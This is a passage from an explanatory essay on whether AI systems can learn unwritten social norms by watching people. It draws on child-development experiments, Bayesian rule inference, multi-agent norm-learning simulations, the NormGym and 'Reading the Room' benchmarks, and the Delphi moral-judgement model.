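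These results don't suggest that video lacks the information needed to learn that hidden objects still exist. Video often shows people and things going out of sight and coming back. But the models so far have mostly learned from clips of a few seconds, which don't train them to remember anything for longer than that. Longer clips may be enough to fix this, or designers may have to build in a memory for each object, as DeepMind did with PLATO.

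## How children learn norms by watching others

A longer memory might let a video model keep track of Mr Hale while he is behind a pillar, but it wouldn't explain why nobody else sits in his chair. Researchers who want machines to learn such customs by watching often point to children. Meltzoff says that children learn how people in their culture act "almost by osmosis". *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, an article from I-LABS, the institute he co-directs, describes learning cultural values by observing behaviour as "the same way that children learn". The comparison is partly right, because children do learn norms by watching. But they sometimes infer a norm from a single example, which is far too little evidence to justify it.

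### The puppet that broke the rules

*The early development of the normative mind* (Paulus and Schmidt) describes an older view that young children follow norms mainly because they rely on adults and fear punishment. This view explains why a child follows a rule more easily than it explains why a child would object when someone else breaks one without harming anyone.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) counted children's protests when a puppet played a game the wrong way. They tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with games such as "daxing", which uses a block and a foam board with a gutter at one end. An experimenter pushed the block into the gutter with a bat and called this daxing. She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated that as a mistake. Then a hand puppet announced that it was going to dax, and tilted the board.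 In a control condition, the experimenter had presented both actions as equally good and named neither.

Three-year-olds often told Max off, for example with "No! It does not go like this!", and did this much less in the control condition. Two-year-olds also protested more when Max made a mistake, but mostly by giving him orders such as "Take the stick!"

Rakoczy and his colleagues tested whether the children just preferred the action that the adult had preferred. They taught another 24 three-year-olds games of this kind, and this time Max always did the same thing, such as building with the blocks. Sometimes he said beforehand that he was joining the game, and sometimes that he would rather build. The children protested far more when he had said he was playing. A dislike of building would not explain this difference, so they evidently thought the rules applied only to players.

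These children had not learned the rules just by watching, since an adult had named the game and shown or explained how to play it. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that rules of this kind are not social norms, because they define the game. Someone who moves a bishop sideways is no longer playing chess, but she hasn't been rude. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much children's protests about game rules reveal about their understanding of norms. The objection is reasonable, but many everyday conventions resemble game rules. A queue, for instance, exists only because people agree on what counts as being next.

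### Norms from a single action

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested whether children infer norms without being taught them. They showed 64 three-year-olds an adult who did something odd with unfamiliar objects but didn't name the action or say it was right. For half the children, he handled the objects as if he knew them well. For the other half, he looked puzzled, said "Huh, what's that?" and seemed to make the action up. In each half, he sat with some of the children, looking at them and using their names, while the others watched him act alone at another table.

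Max then used the objects differently. Children protested in an average of 2.47 of four tasks when the adult had seemed to know what he was doing, but in only 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether the adult had addressed the children made no difference. This is evidence against the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that children treat what they see as general knowledge when an adult signals that it is meant for them. But the adult was in the room, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that infants learn poorly from screens.

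Some of the same researchers later published *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016). Each experiment had 48 three-year-olds in three groups. In the second experiment, an experimenter found rubbish on the child's chair and put it in a trash bag. Later a woman rummaged in the bag, laughed at what she found and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a broken snail shell along with a piece of wood. Max then pushed the shell in a slightly different way. The first experiment was similar, except that the objects came from the woman's own bag and some looked like proper tools. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which the children protested.

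| | Woman shows the child | Child sees her do it on purpose | Child sees her do it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from her own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Objects from the trash bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Most children did not protest at most of Max's deviations, at least with the rubbish. Some may have been too shy to speak up. But Max had made mistakes in a warm-up session, which may have encouraged the children to correct him, and the researchers excluded the few who never did. The warm-up and the exclusion rule were the same for every group, so they can't explain why an accident produced so few protests. *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019) reports corrections by even younger children.

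The children had little evidence of a norm, since they had seen only one woman play with rubbish and nobody demand it of others. They must have already expected that when an adult does something deliberate and otherwise pointless, that is how it is done. This is probably right quite often, because much of what adults do for no visible reason, such as clinking glasses, is a convention. A machine with the same expectation could learn conventions from very little data. But it would also mistake people's quirks for rules. A robot that had once seen a cook tap the lid of the soup pot might correct other cooks for not tapping it.

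### Copying useless steps

Children also copy actions that plainly have no effect. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps in the demonstration. Zimmer (2005) describes a black box with a door on one side and a bolt across the top. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees and children often copied every step. When it was transparent and the useless steps were easy to identify, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children still copied them.

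Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary steps over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that researchers have found it in several cultures and in adults, but not in other apes. It also happens outside the laboratory. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box in Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it with some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all the unnecessary steps, though they didn't know they were in an experiment and nobody pressured them.

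One explanation is that children mistake the useless steps for causes. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop three- to five-year-olds from over-imitating. They first trained 63 children to spot "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. Then an adult took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, and left the room. The children performed the useless step far more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

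The children kept copying the unnecessary actions even after the experimenter had told them the study was over and asked them to check quickly whether the turtles were back in place, although copying became less common on one of the three objects. Warning 29 other children directly to leave out anything "silly and extra" had no reliable effect. Yet the children didn't copy blindly. When the adult had turned a wire cage by an awkward handle, 78% of those who copied the useless turn found an easier way to do it. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions on a new object are causally necessary.

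The rival explanation is that children know the step does nothing but think it belongs to the activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe such steps as conventionally rather than causally essential, and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) report results that they think causal confusion can't readily explain. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* gives perhaps the most direct evidence. The children in that study saw useless steps performed on familiar objects, and 62% copied at least one. Older children copied more. Children who copied a step rated it as sillier than children who didn't, so they are unlikely to have thought it was necessary.

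Both explanations are probably right for different cases. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* found that children copied more when they couldn't see how the box worked, as expected if they were unsure which steps mattered. But Over and Carpenter (2013) point out that a causal mistake doesn't explain why children are selective about what they imitate.

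The two explanations would lead a learner to behave differently. If a robot infers that tapping the lid makes the soup heat up, it will tap even when it is alone, and predict cold soup if somebody forgets. If it infers that tapping is a custom, it will predict that the soup will still get hot but that others will disapprove of the person who forgot. Video in which everyone taps can't show which explanation is right, because the soup gets hot and nobody has any reason to disapprove.

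### Telling morality from convention

Mikhail noted that small children distinguish moral norms from conventions. Since around 1980, Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and others have asked preschool children about different kinds of wrongdoing. According to Rakoczy and colleagues, the children say that conventional rules are easier to change and depend more on the setting than moral ones. For example, a child may accept that another nursery could allow pyjamas, but not that it could make hitting all right.

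In a well-run nursery, children rarely hit each other or wear pyjamas, and the teacher corrects them if they do either. The most obvious difference is that a child who has been hit cries. A camera can record the crying, but a child watching also knows what being hit feels like, so she probably doesn't need many examples to work out what is wrong with it.

Adults also help children learn norms by telling them, for example, that hitting hurts. Schmidt and colleagues, whose experiments used no instruction, write that young children typically learn norms from what adults tell them. That instruction mostly concerns particular acts. A parent says "give your sister half" without explaining how much a sister's interests should count in general, so the child still has to work out the principle.

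The interview findings don't fully fit the puppet experiments, in which three-year-olds enforced rules that somebody had just made up. Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that young children may understand that a practice has rules before they understand that the rules could have been different. Younger children tend to fail questions such as whether cows could have been called horses, though this may be because they find it hard to reason about how things could have been different.

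### Toddlers who give away their fruit

Research on toddlers inspired the AI experiment with onion soup by Oliveira and colleagues. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020) describes an experiment in which a man seemed to drop a piece of fruit by accident, close to a 19-month-old but out of his own reach. He stretched out his hand for it without asking. Of 24 infants, 14 picked up at least one piece and gave it to him. When he threw the fruit down on purpose and didn't reach for it, only one of 24 did. In a repeat of the experiment with infants who were due for a meal, nine of 24 gave fruit when the man reached for it, and none did when he didn't.

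In *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, Barragan and Meltzoff (2021) repeated the experiment with infants' own bottles and favourite toys. Nineteen of 48 infants handed over at least one item, compared with none of 48 when the man had thrown the items down.

The infants' behaviour may not be altruistic. Barragan and Meltzoff acknowledge that the infants may have taken the outstretched hand as an order. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* classifies the fruit task as helping someone reach something rather than sharing food.

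The researchers also compared family backgrounds across all 192 infants in the two papers. The share of trials in which infants handed something over was about 23 percentage points higher for those with an Asian or Hispanic/Latino background than for other infants, and about 9 points higher for those with siblings than for those without. The first difference was about 31 points in the 2020 paper alone, so it was presumably smaller among the newer infants. It also rests on very few children, since only 12 of the 192 were Hispanic or Latino and seven were Asian, plus some of the infants whose parents listed more than one race. About half of all the infants were in the control condition, where almost none gave anything away.

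Barragan and colleagues advised caution about the result and noted that they had no data on families' income or education. Joseph (2025), writing for their university in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, was less cautious and said that children raised in Latino American culture showed "an extraordinary amount of generosity".

More importantly for the comparison with machines, nobody recorded what the infants had seen at home. Barragan and Meltzoff suggest that parents' values "leak out" through their behaviour and that infants pick them up mainly by watching. That may well be true, but they present it as speculation and say their data don't permit causal conclusions. The infants could equally have learned from how their parents treated them, or from adults praising them for handing things over.

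### Inferring how much other people count

A more precise account of how a child might get from other people's choices to values of her own comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. In their mathematical model, a child watches people make decisions and infers how much weight each of them gives to everybody's welfare. The value of an outcome to person *i* is

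*U*ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)*R*ᵢ + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

*R*ᵢ is how good the outcome is for person *i*, and *R*ⱼ is how good it is for another person, *j*. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much *i* cares about others as opposed to herself. The weight she gives to *j* is αᵢⱼ, and Σ adds up the terms for everyone else.

Suppose a child watches her mother and a neighbour. With only one other person involved, α can be set to 1. The last piece of cake is worth 4 to the mother and 6 to the neighbour, so for the mother, keeping it has a value of 4(1 − γ) and giving it away has a value of 6γ. If she gives it away, 6γ is probably more than 4(1 − γ), which puts γ above 0.4. The next day she keeps an umbrella that is worth 4 to her and 3 to the neighbour. This time 3γ is probably less than 4(1 − γ), which puts γ below about 0.57. Together, the two choices suggest that γ is between 0.4 and 0.57. The model allows for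 people's mistakes, so the child ends up with probabilities rather than firm limits.

To predict how her mother would treat someone new, the child needs to know why her mother gives people the weights she does. In the model, the weights come from a few kinds of relationship, such as being family, belonging to the same group, returning favours or simply being a person:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ *w*ₚ*f*ₚ(*i*, *j*)

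Here *f*ₚ is 1 if relationship *p* holds between the two people and 0 otherwise, *w*ₚ is how much that relationship matters to *i*, and φᵢⱼ is any personal attachment. If the mother gives 0.3 to family and 0.1 to everybody, and the other relationships don't apply, a cousin the child has never met counts for 0.4 and a stranger for 0.1. The child also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so learning about one neighbour helps her predict the next.

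Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 20 simulated people, not on children. The simulated learner observed between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by its family and its own group. It soon inferred their weights well, but its estimates for outsiders remained uncertain. It had advantages over a real observer because it was given information about who was related to whom, how much each outcome was worth to each person and which kinds of relationship might matter. The model also assumes that people usually choose what they value, which rules out the perverse explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

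A child can work out her mother's values without sharing them. In the model, the more she values someone, the more strongly she adjusts her own weights towards theirs. At first she may value only her mother. But if she adopts her mother's concern for the neighbours, she comes to value the neighbours too, and their values begin to influence hers.

A second process can lead a child to moral beliefs that nobody around her holds. When she becomes attached to someone her principles tell her to disregard, she changes the principles to fit the attachment. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. The process also works in reverse, so hatred of one outsider can make a child care less about all outsiders.

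### What the child brings

Children in these experiments paid close attention to what people meant to do. When the woman with the trash bag said "Oops!" after making the same movement by accident rather than on purpose, the children drew hardly any conclusions about how Max should behave. A model trained on enough video might learn to distinguish deliberate from accidental actions, since recordings include tone of voice and posture, which help to predict what people do next. V-JEPA 2 can already predict a cook's next action correctly fairly often. Video models' lack of a child's sense of intention may therefore be temporary.

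It is harder to see how training on video would give a machine a wish to belong. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe one account of over-imitation in which children copy another person exactly to bond with that person or to show that they belong to the group. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children's readiness to see norms everywhere may come from an early motivation to identify with their cultural group. That would explain why a three-year-old corrects a puppet even though she gains nothing by it. Training rewards a video model equally for predicting a custom and for predicting the movement of a shadow.

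In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the child adopts things from others only if she already values somebody. A learner that valued nobody could still infer everyone's weights correctly, but it would have no reason to adopt any of them. A designer could make a machine value somebody by setting φ by hand, but would first have to decide whose values the machine should adopt.

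## Can a machine infer an unwritten rule from conduct and punishment?

A machine with no wish to belong to a group might still work out the group's rules. Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm from one pointless action by one adult, and they are bound to be wrong fairly often. A more careful learner needs a way to decide how much evidence is enough, which probability theory provides.

### Two doors to the garden

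Suppose the care home's dining room has two doors to the garden. The new assistant wonders whether an unwritten rule forbids using the left one, and gives this a probability of 0.1. If there is no rule, she expects 80% of people to take the left door because it is closer to the tables. If there is a rule, she expects only 5% to take it, because some people forget.

Then she sees someone take the right door. The probability of this is 0.95 if there is a rule and 0.20 if there isn't, so it is 4.75 times as likely with a rule. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by that number. Her odds started at 1 to 9, so after three people have gone right they are

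(1/9) × (0.95/0.20)³ ≈ 11.9

or about 12 to 1, which is a probability of 0.92. After the first person it was 0.35, and after the second 0.71.

If the right door had been the shorter one, and 80% of people would have taken it even without a rule, she would have learned very little from the same three people. Each would have multiplied her odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and all three together would have raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.16. She would have had to watch 27 people to become as confident as she was after three in the first case. Conduct is better evidence of a rule when people do something they would otherwise have avoided. The observer therefore needs some idea of what people want, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, before she can notice that a rule is constraining them.

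The calculation also assumes that the three people chose independently. If the second and third copied the first, she has seen only one independent choice.

Punishment adds a different kind of evidence. Suppose a fourth person takes the left door. If the assistant leaves before seeing how anyone reacts, the probability of a rule drops from 0.92 to 0.43. Suppose also that people scold a rule-breaker half the time, and someone who has broken no rule 1% of the time. If she stays and hears a scolding, the probability rises to 0.97, almost as high as if the fourth person had gone right. If nobody says anything, it falls to 0.27, because silence is also evidence when she was in a position to hear a scolding.

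### Learning rules without punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built artificial agents that learn norms by observing others. The agents pick apples in a simple simulated world, where the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent assumes that the others share one set of norms and mostly follow it while pursuing their own interests. It also assumes that the others know the norms for certain. This assumption is often false, but it saves the agent from working out what everyone believes about everyone else's beliefs.

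The norms are formal rules, either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition names an action and the result that makes it forbidden, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner agent must clean it within 20 steps.

For each possible norm *ν*, the learner updates its belief after seeing the others' actions *a*:

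new P(*ν*) ∝ P(*a* | *ν*) × old P(*ν*)

It finds P(*a* | *ν*) by working out how the others would plan if *ν* were in force. It assumes that they usually choose the better option, the same assumption the robot made when it watched staff carry lunch. It can therefore calculate the numbers that the assistant had to guess for the two doors.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned from penalties by trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the obligation did not exist.

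The learner also inferred too many rules. By the end it was confident of 83% of the norms in force, on average, but only 32% of the rules it was confident of were among those norms. Some of the extra rules were harmless because they followed from actual norms, as a duty to clean a river that is 40% dirty follows from a duty to clean one that is 30% dirty. Others came from coincidences. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move about while it was very dirty, and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute part of the problem to a shortcut in the calculation. The learner judged each rule separately, so a rule still got credit for evidence that a similar rule had already explained.

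The researchers tested whether norms could outlast the agents that started them by giving six agents limited lifespans and replacing each one that died with a newcomer that knew none of the norms. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied only to agents in a particular role, so a newcomer had just one older agent to learn it from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation before they had finished carrying it out.

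In another experiment, three agents started with no norms and came to agree on some. They tried out possible rules and took each other's attempts as evidence. Many of the rules they settled on served no purpose. A team of care home robots that learned only from each other might do the same, and the residents would have to live with customs that no person had wanted.

The speed of learning depended on help from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, who supplied the language for stating rules and a list of 68 candidates, including the five correct ones. The learner couldn't have discovered a rule that wasn't on the list. Without "this chair belongs to whoever has always sat in it" on the list, it couldn't have learned that rule from watching Mr Hale, however long it watched. A language model can put almost any rule into words, so it doesn't have this limitation, but it has far more possible rules to choose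 between.

### Normative competence and silly rules

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that machines need a general ability to pick up rules more than a list of them. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this ability normative competence. A competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour they were for, and adjusts what it does. It is competent to within ε if, on average over the communities it might enter, it does at most ε worse than an agent that already knows the rules. If the only way to learn some rule is to break it and be punished, no agent can bring ε down to zero.

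They distinguish competence from compliance, which means keeping to the rules even when a breach would probably go unpunished.

Their account starts from punishment because, in their view, a norm exists where people reliably punish the same things. They focus mainly on punishment by third parties, who were not harmed themselves, and they count mockery, criticism and exclusion as punishment. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a community could have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. Such a norm would be among the hardest for a machine to learn by watching.

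Communities punish many acts that do no direct harm. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with most dress codes. They stress that such rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four hours or more a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, pass every part through smoke and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes his arrows much too long, with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

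A machine that watched the Awá to learn what makes an arrow fly might sensibly leave out the smoke and use whatever feathers were available, but doing so would break several of their rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also offer a reason why groups have so many silly rules. People want to know whether others in their group will stand up for them if somebody wrongs them, but serious wrongs are rare. Silly rules give them many low-stakes chances to find out. In their simulations, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving a false alarm about whether members still punished breaches, and they broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed. This worked only if enforcing the rules took little effort. Otherwise, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed first. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that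 learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them learn both to comply and to enforce.

Silly rules are a good test of whether language models can infer norms. Models have read about queues and table manners, so they can follow many real norms without inferring anything. But a model cannot have read that people in a certain café must leave by the left door, and it could not work out that rule by reasoning about harm or fairness. The test is harder than ordinary life in one way, because a new assistant at a care home can draw on what she knows about other care homes, and most of the customs she meets will resemble ones she has met before.

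### A café with hidden rules

*NormGym*, published in November 2026 by Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Hadfield, describes a test of this kind. A newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, where five to nine other agents are going about their business. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. One hidden norm applies to everybody, and any agent that breaks it gets a red cross that all the others can see for one step. Reaching a goal earns the newcomer 10 points and breaking the norm loses it 20, so one breach cancels the points for both goals.

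The 50 norms fall into four families. Access norms limit where agents may go, for example by forbidding anyone to leave by the left door. Procedure norms govern how or when agents may move, for example only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms require the queue at the counter to form an odd shape, such as a zigzag. Allocation norms divide things among agents, for example by sending those in orange, green and blue shirts to different doors.

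The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At least one of the other agents doesn't know it either and keeps getting punished. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze that belief and test the newcomer in the same café and in a place with a different layout, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm. The table gives the percentage of joint successes in the café, and its last column gives the overall percentage for new layouts.

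| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All | All, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

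The models could do the task itself. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals in the café when breaches are ignored. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so it could follow the norm once it knew it, and most of its failures came from not having worked it out. Four smaller models with public weights scored between 0% and 3.3%.

The human figure uses only the best person's result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The result shows that people can solve the task, but a typical person would probably score lower, and we can't tell from these figures whether Opus 5 is worse than a typical person.

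The researchers also trained two versions of a simpler kind of network by trial and error, with a million steps on each norm. The better version reached 12.7%. Both versions waited on more than half of their steps and never moved in about a fifth of the test runs. Apparently they had learned that moving gets punished, but not which moves are punished.

### Learning only from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked how the models' stated beliefs changed after different events. The beliefs improved most when a model had just been penalised itself, less when it had seen another agent penalised, and hardly at all when it had seen others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, but the models kept breaking norms afterwards. The human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

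In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without getting a red cross. In the garden doors example, a single unpunished breach cut the probability of a rule from 0.92 to 0.27. In NormGym every breach brings a penalty, so one unpunished breach should have refuted the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped it only when it received a penalty itself.

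The design of the test may have contributed to this. The models' memory consisted of a text record of the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps on which they had been penalised. The record listed where the other agents had been but not whether anyone had penalised them. Another agent's penalty appeared only as a red cross in the picture for that step, whereas the model's own penalties also appeared in words. A model could keep a record of another agent's penalty only by mentioning it in its own notes. People presumably remembered these penalties without being prompted, so the models' need for a note may be a real weakness. Adding one line about them to the record would show how much of the difference the omission explains. Memory made a great difference to GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The NormGym study did not include that model or other newer ones, which might do considerably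 better.

The models also invented rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did. When the researchers split Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case, it described the queue correctly but added areas that agents supposedly had to avoid. Extra rules like these may do little harm in a café, where the model only takes a longer route, but a care robot that thought it had to stay out of half the building would be less useful.

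Fine-tuning helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, with four billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training combined choosing a permitted move with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. After this training, 83.6% of the model's judgements were correct on norms it had never seen. But when it had to learn a new norm in the café by itself, its joint success rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

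### Copying everything to be safe

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can tell an enforced norm from a personal habit. A small language model joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. These two shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden style rule, one of 48, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they answered "No response." without explaining why.

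A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norms, even when a much stronger model wrote its answers. It did better with an extra component that looked for a norm in the insiders' messages and edited the newcomer's answers to match. But when the researchers gave individual insiders habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component concluded that every response also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

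This looks like the over-imitation psychologists have found in children, and it isn't obviously a mistake. If adding a triangle carries no penalty and leaving out the right symbol means exclusion, copying everything is safe. But nobody ever turns away a newcomer that copies everything, so it can't find out which symbol mattered. It would learn more by leaving some out. If only one of four candidate symbols is enforced, it could find that symbol in two attempts. It would first include two of them and see whether the group replies, which shows which pair contains the enforced symbol, and then test one symbol from that pair.

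Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the insiders habits that would use up that limit if copied, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Earlier research cited in the paper found that children copy fewer useless steps when they lose something by copying. The models mostly kept copying the habits and ran out of room for both the norm and the answer. With the component that had worked best until then, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

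NormGym reports more favourable results. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still had a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm, though on one of the other two it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing. The two studies used different models, and NormGym ran this test only on norms the model had already mastered. NormGym's penalty was also easier to interpret, because a red cross appears straight after the forbidden move, whereas the other study's "No response." could be about anything in a message of several hundred words.

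### Punishment outside the laboratory

In real life, people usually show disapproval by not responding rather than by clearly marking an act as wrong, and the disapproval often comes late. If a resident is cold towards the assistant at supper, the cause may be any of a dozen things the assistant did that afternoon. She can narrow it down over several days by noticing which of them always come before the resident's coldness, but only if she varies what she does.

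Other sanctions are hidden. A manager may speak to someone in private, or colleagues may stop inviting that person to coffee. If an observer sees a breach and hears no scolding, the silence is therefore much weaker evidence that the conduct is allowed. NormGym's newcomers never had this problem, because all penalties were public and immediate.

Penalties can also come from one person's temper. If Mr Hale shouts at a visitor for sitting by the window, that shows what he wants, but a norm requires that enough other people demand it too. Hadfield and her colleagues' emphasis on third parties is useful here. A nurse who asks the visitor to move, although the chair is not hers, is better evidence of a norm than Mr Hale's shouting.

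Unfair punishment is harder to deal with. Suppose permanent staff use the left door freely but scold agency workers who do the same. A learner that went by penalties would conclude that agency workers must use the one on the right, and this would correctly predict who gets into trouble. NormGym includes norms of this form, which assign doors and seats by shirt colour, and it rewards a model for obeying them. Hadfield and her colleagues want machines to have something like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who asks whether an act deserves blame as well as whether it will attract any. An undeserved scolding sounds the same as a deserved one, so a machine can't learn from penalties alone whether an act deserves blame.

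For many norms, it is easier for people to infer the rule and tell it to the machine. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one player steers a car, the other steers a pedestrian, and both want to cross first. They compared encounters that went well with those that went badly and found three principles: the players should make it clear early who will go first, one should yield if the other presses on, and both should respect whoever has the advantage at the start. Five language models coordinated better with recorded human players when their instructions included these principles. A smaller system trained on the principles then played live against people, and its games earned 43% more points than games between two people.

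Neither NormGym nor the discussion test lets the newcomer ask a question, because the answer would reveal the norm. A robot in a care home could ask, but it would first have to notice that there was something to ask about. If it saw only an empty chair by the window, it would have no reason to ask.

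## How well models judge conduct after learning from text and video

A robot in a care home could learn some customs from text instead of working them all out from how people behave and what they get scolded for. People have written a great deal about opening other people's letters, jumping queues and talking during films, so a model trained on text has had many chances to learn their views. In Li and colleagues' café, where no model could have read about the norm beforehand, the best model succeeded only 55.3% of the time. Models can do much better on familiar norms, sometimes better than most people, but small changes in wording can alter their judgments.

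### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action, and Delphi replied with a verdict such as "it's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 discovering people's moral principles by collecting their judgements on many particular cases and looking for patterns.

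Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from a language model with 11 billion parameters that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. They made Norm Bank by combining four existing datasets and using templates to get several examples out of one judgement, so it contains fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. For instance, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also produced the statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind".

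Delphi was right on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training, while GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Delphi could also take context into account. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

The public soon found less sensible verdicts from Delphi. It judged becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable", according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi did not object to spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and called it wasteful only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

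Jiang and colleagues measured bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to form statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these statements, most often those about people of low social status, such as the poor and the homeless. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have reflected how the world is rather than a judgement about how it ought to be, since poor people in some places have few rights in practice.

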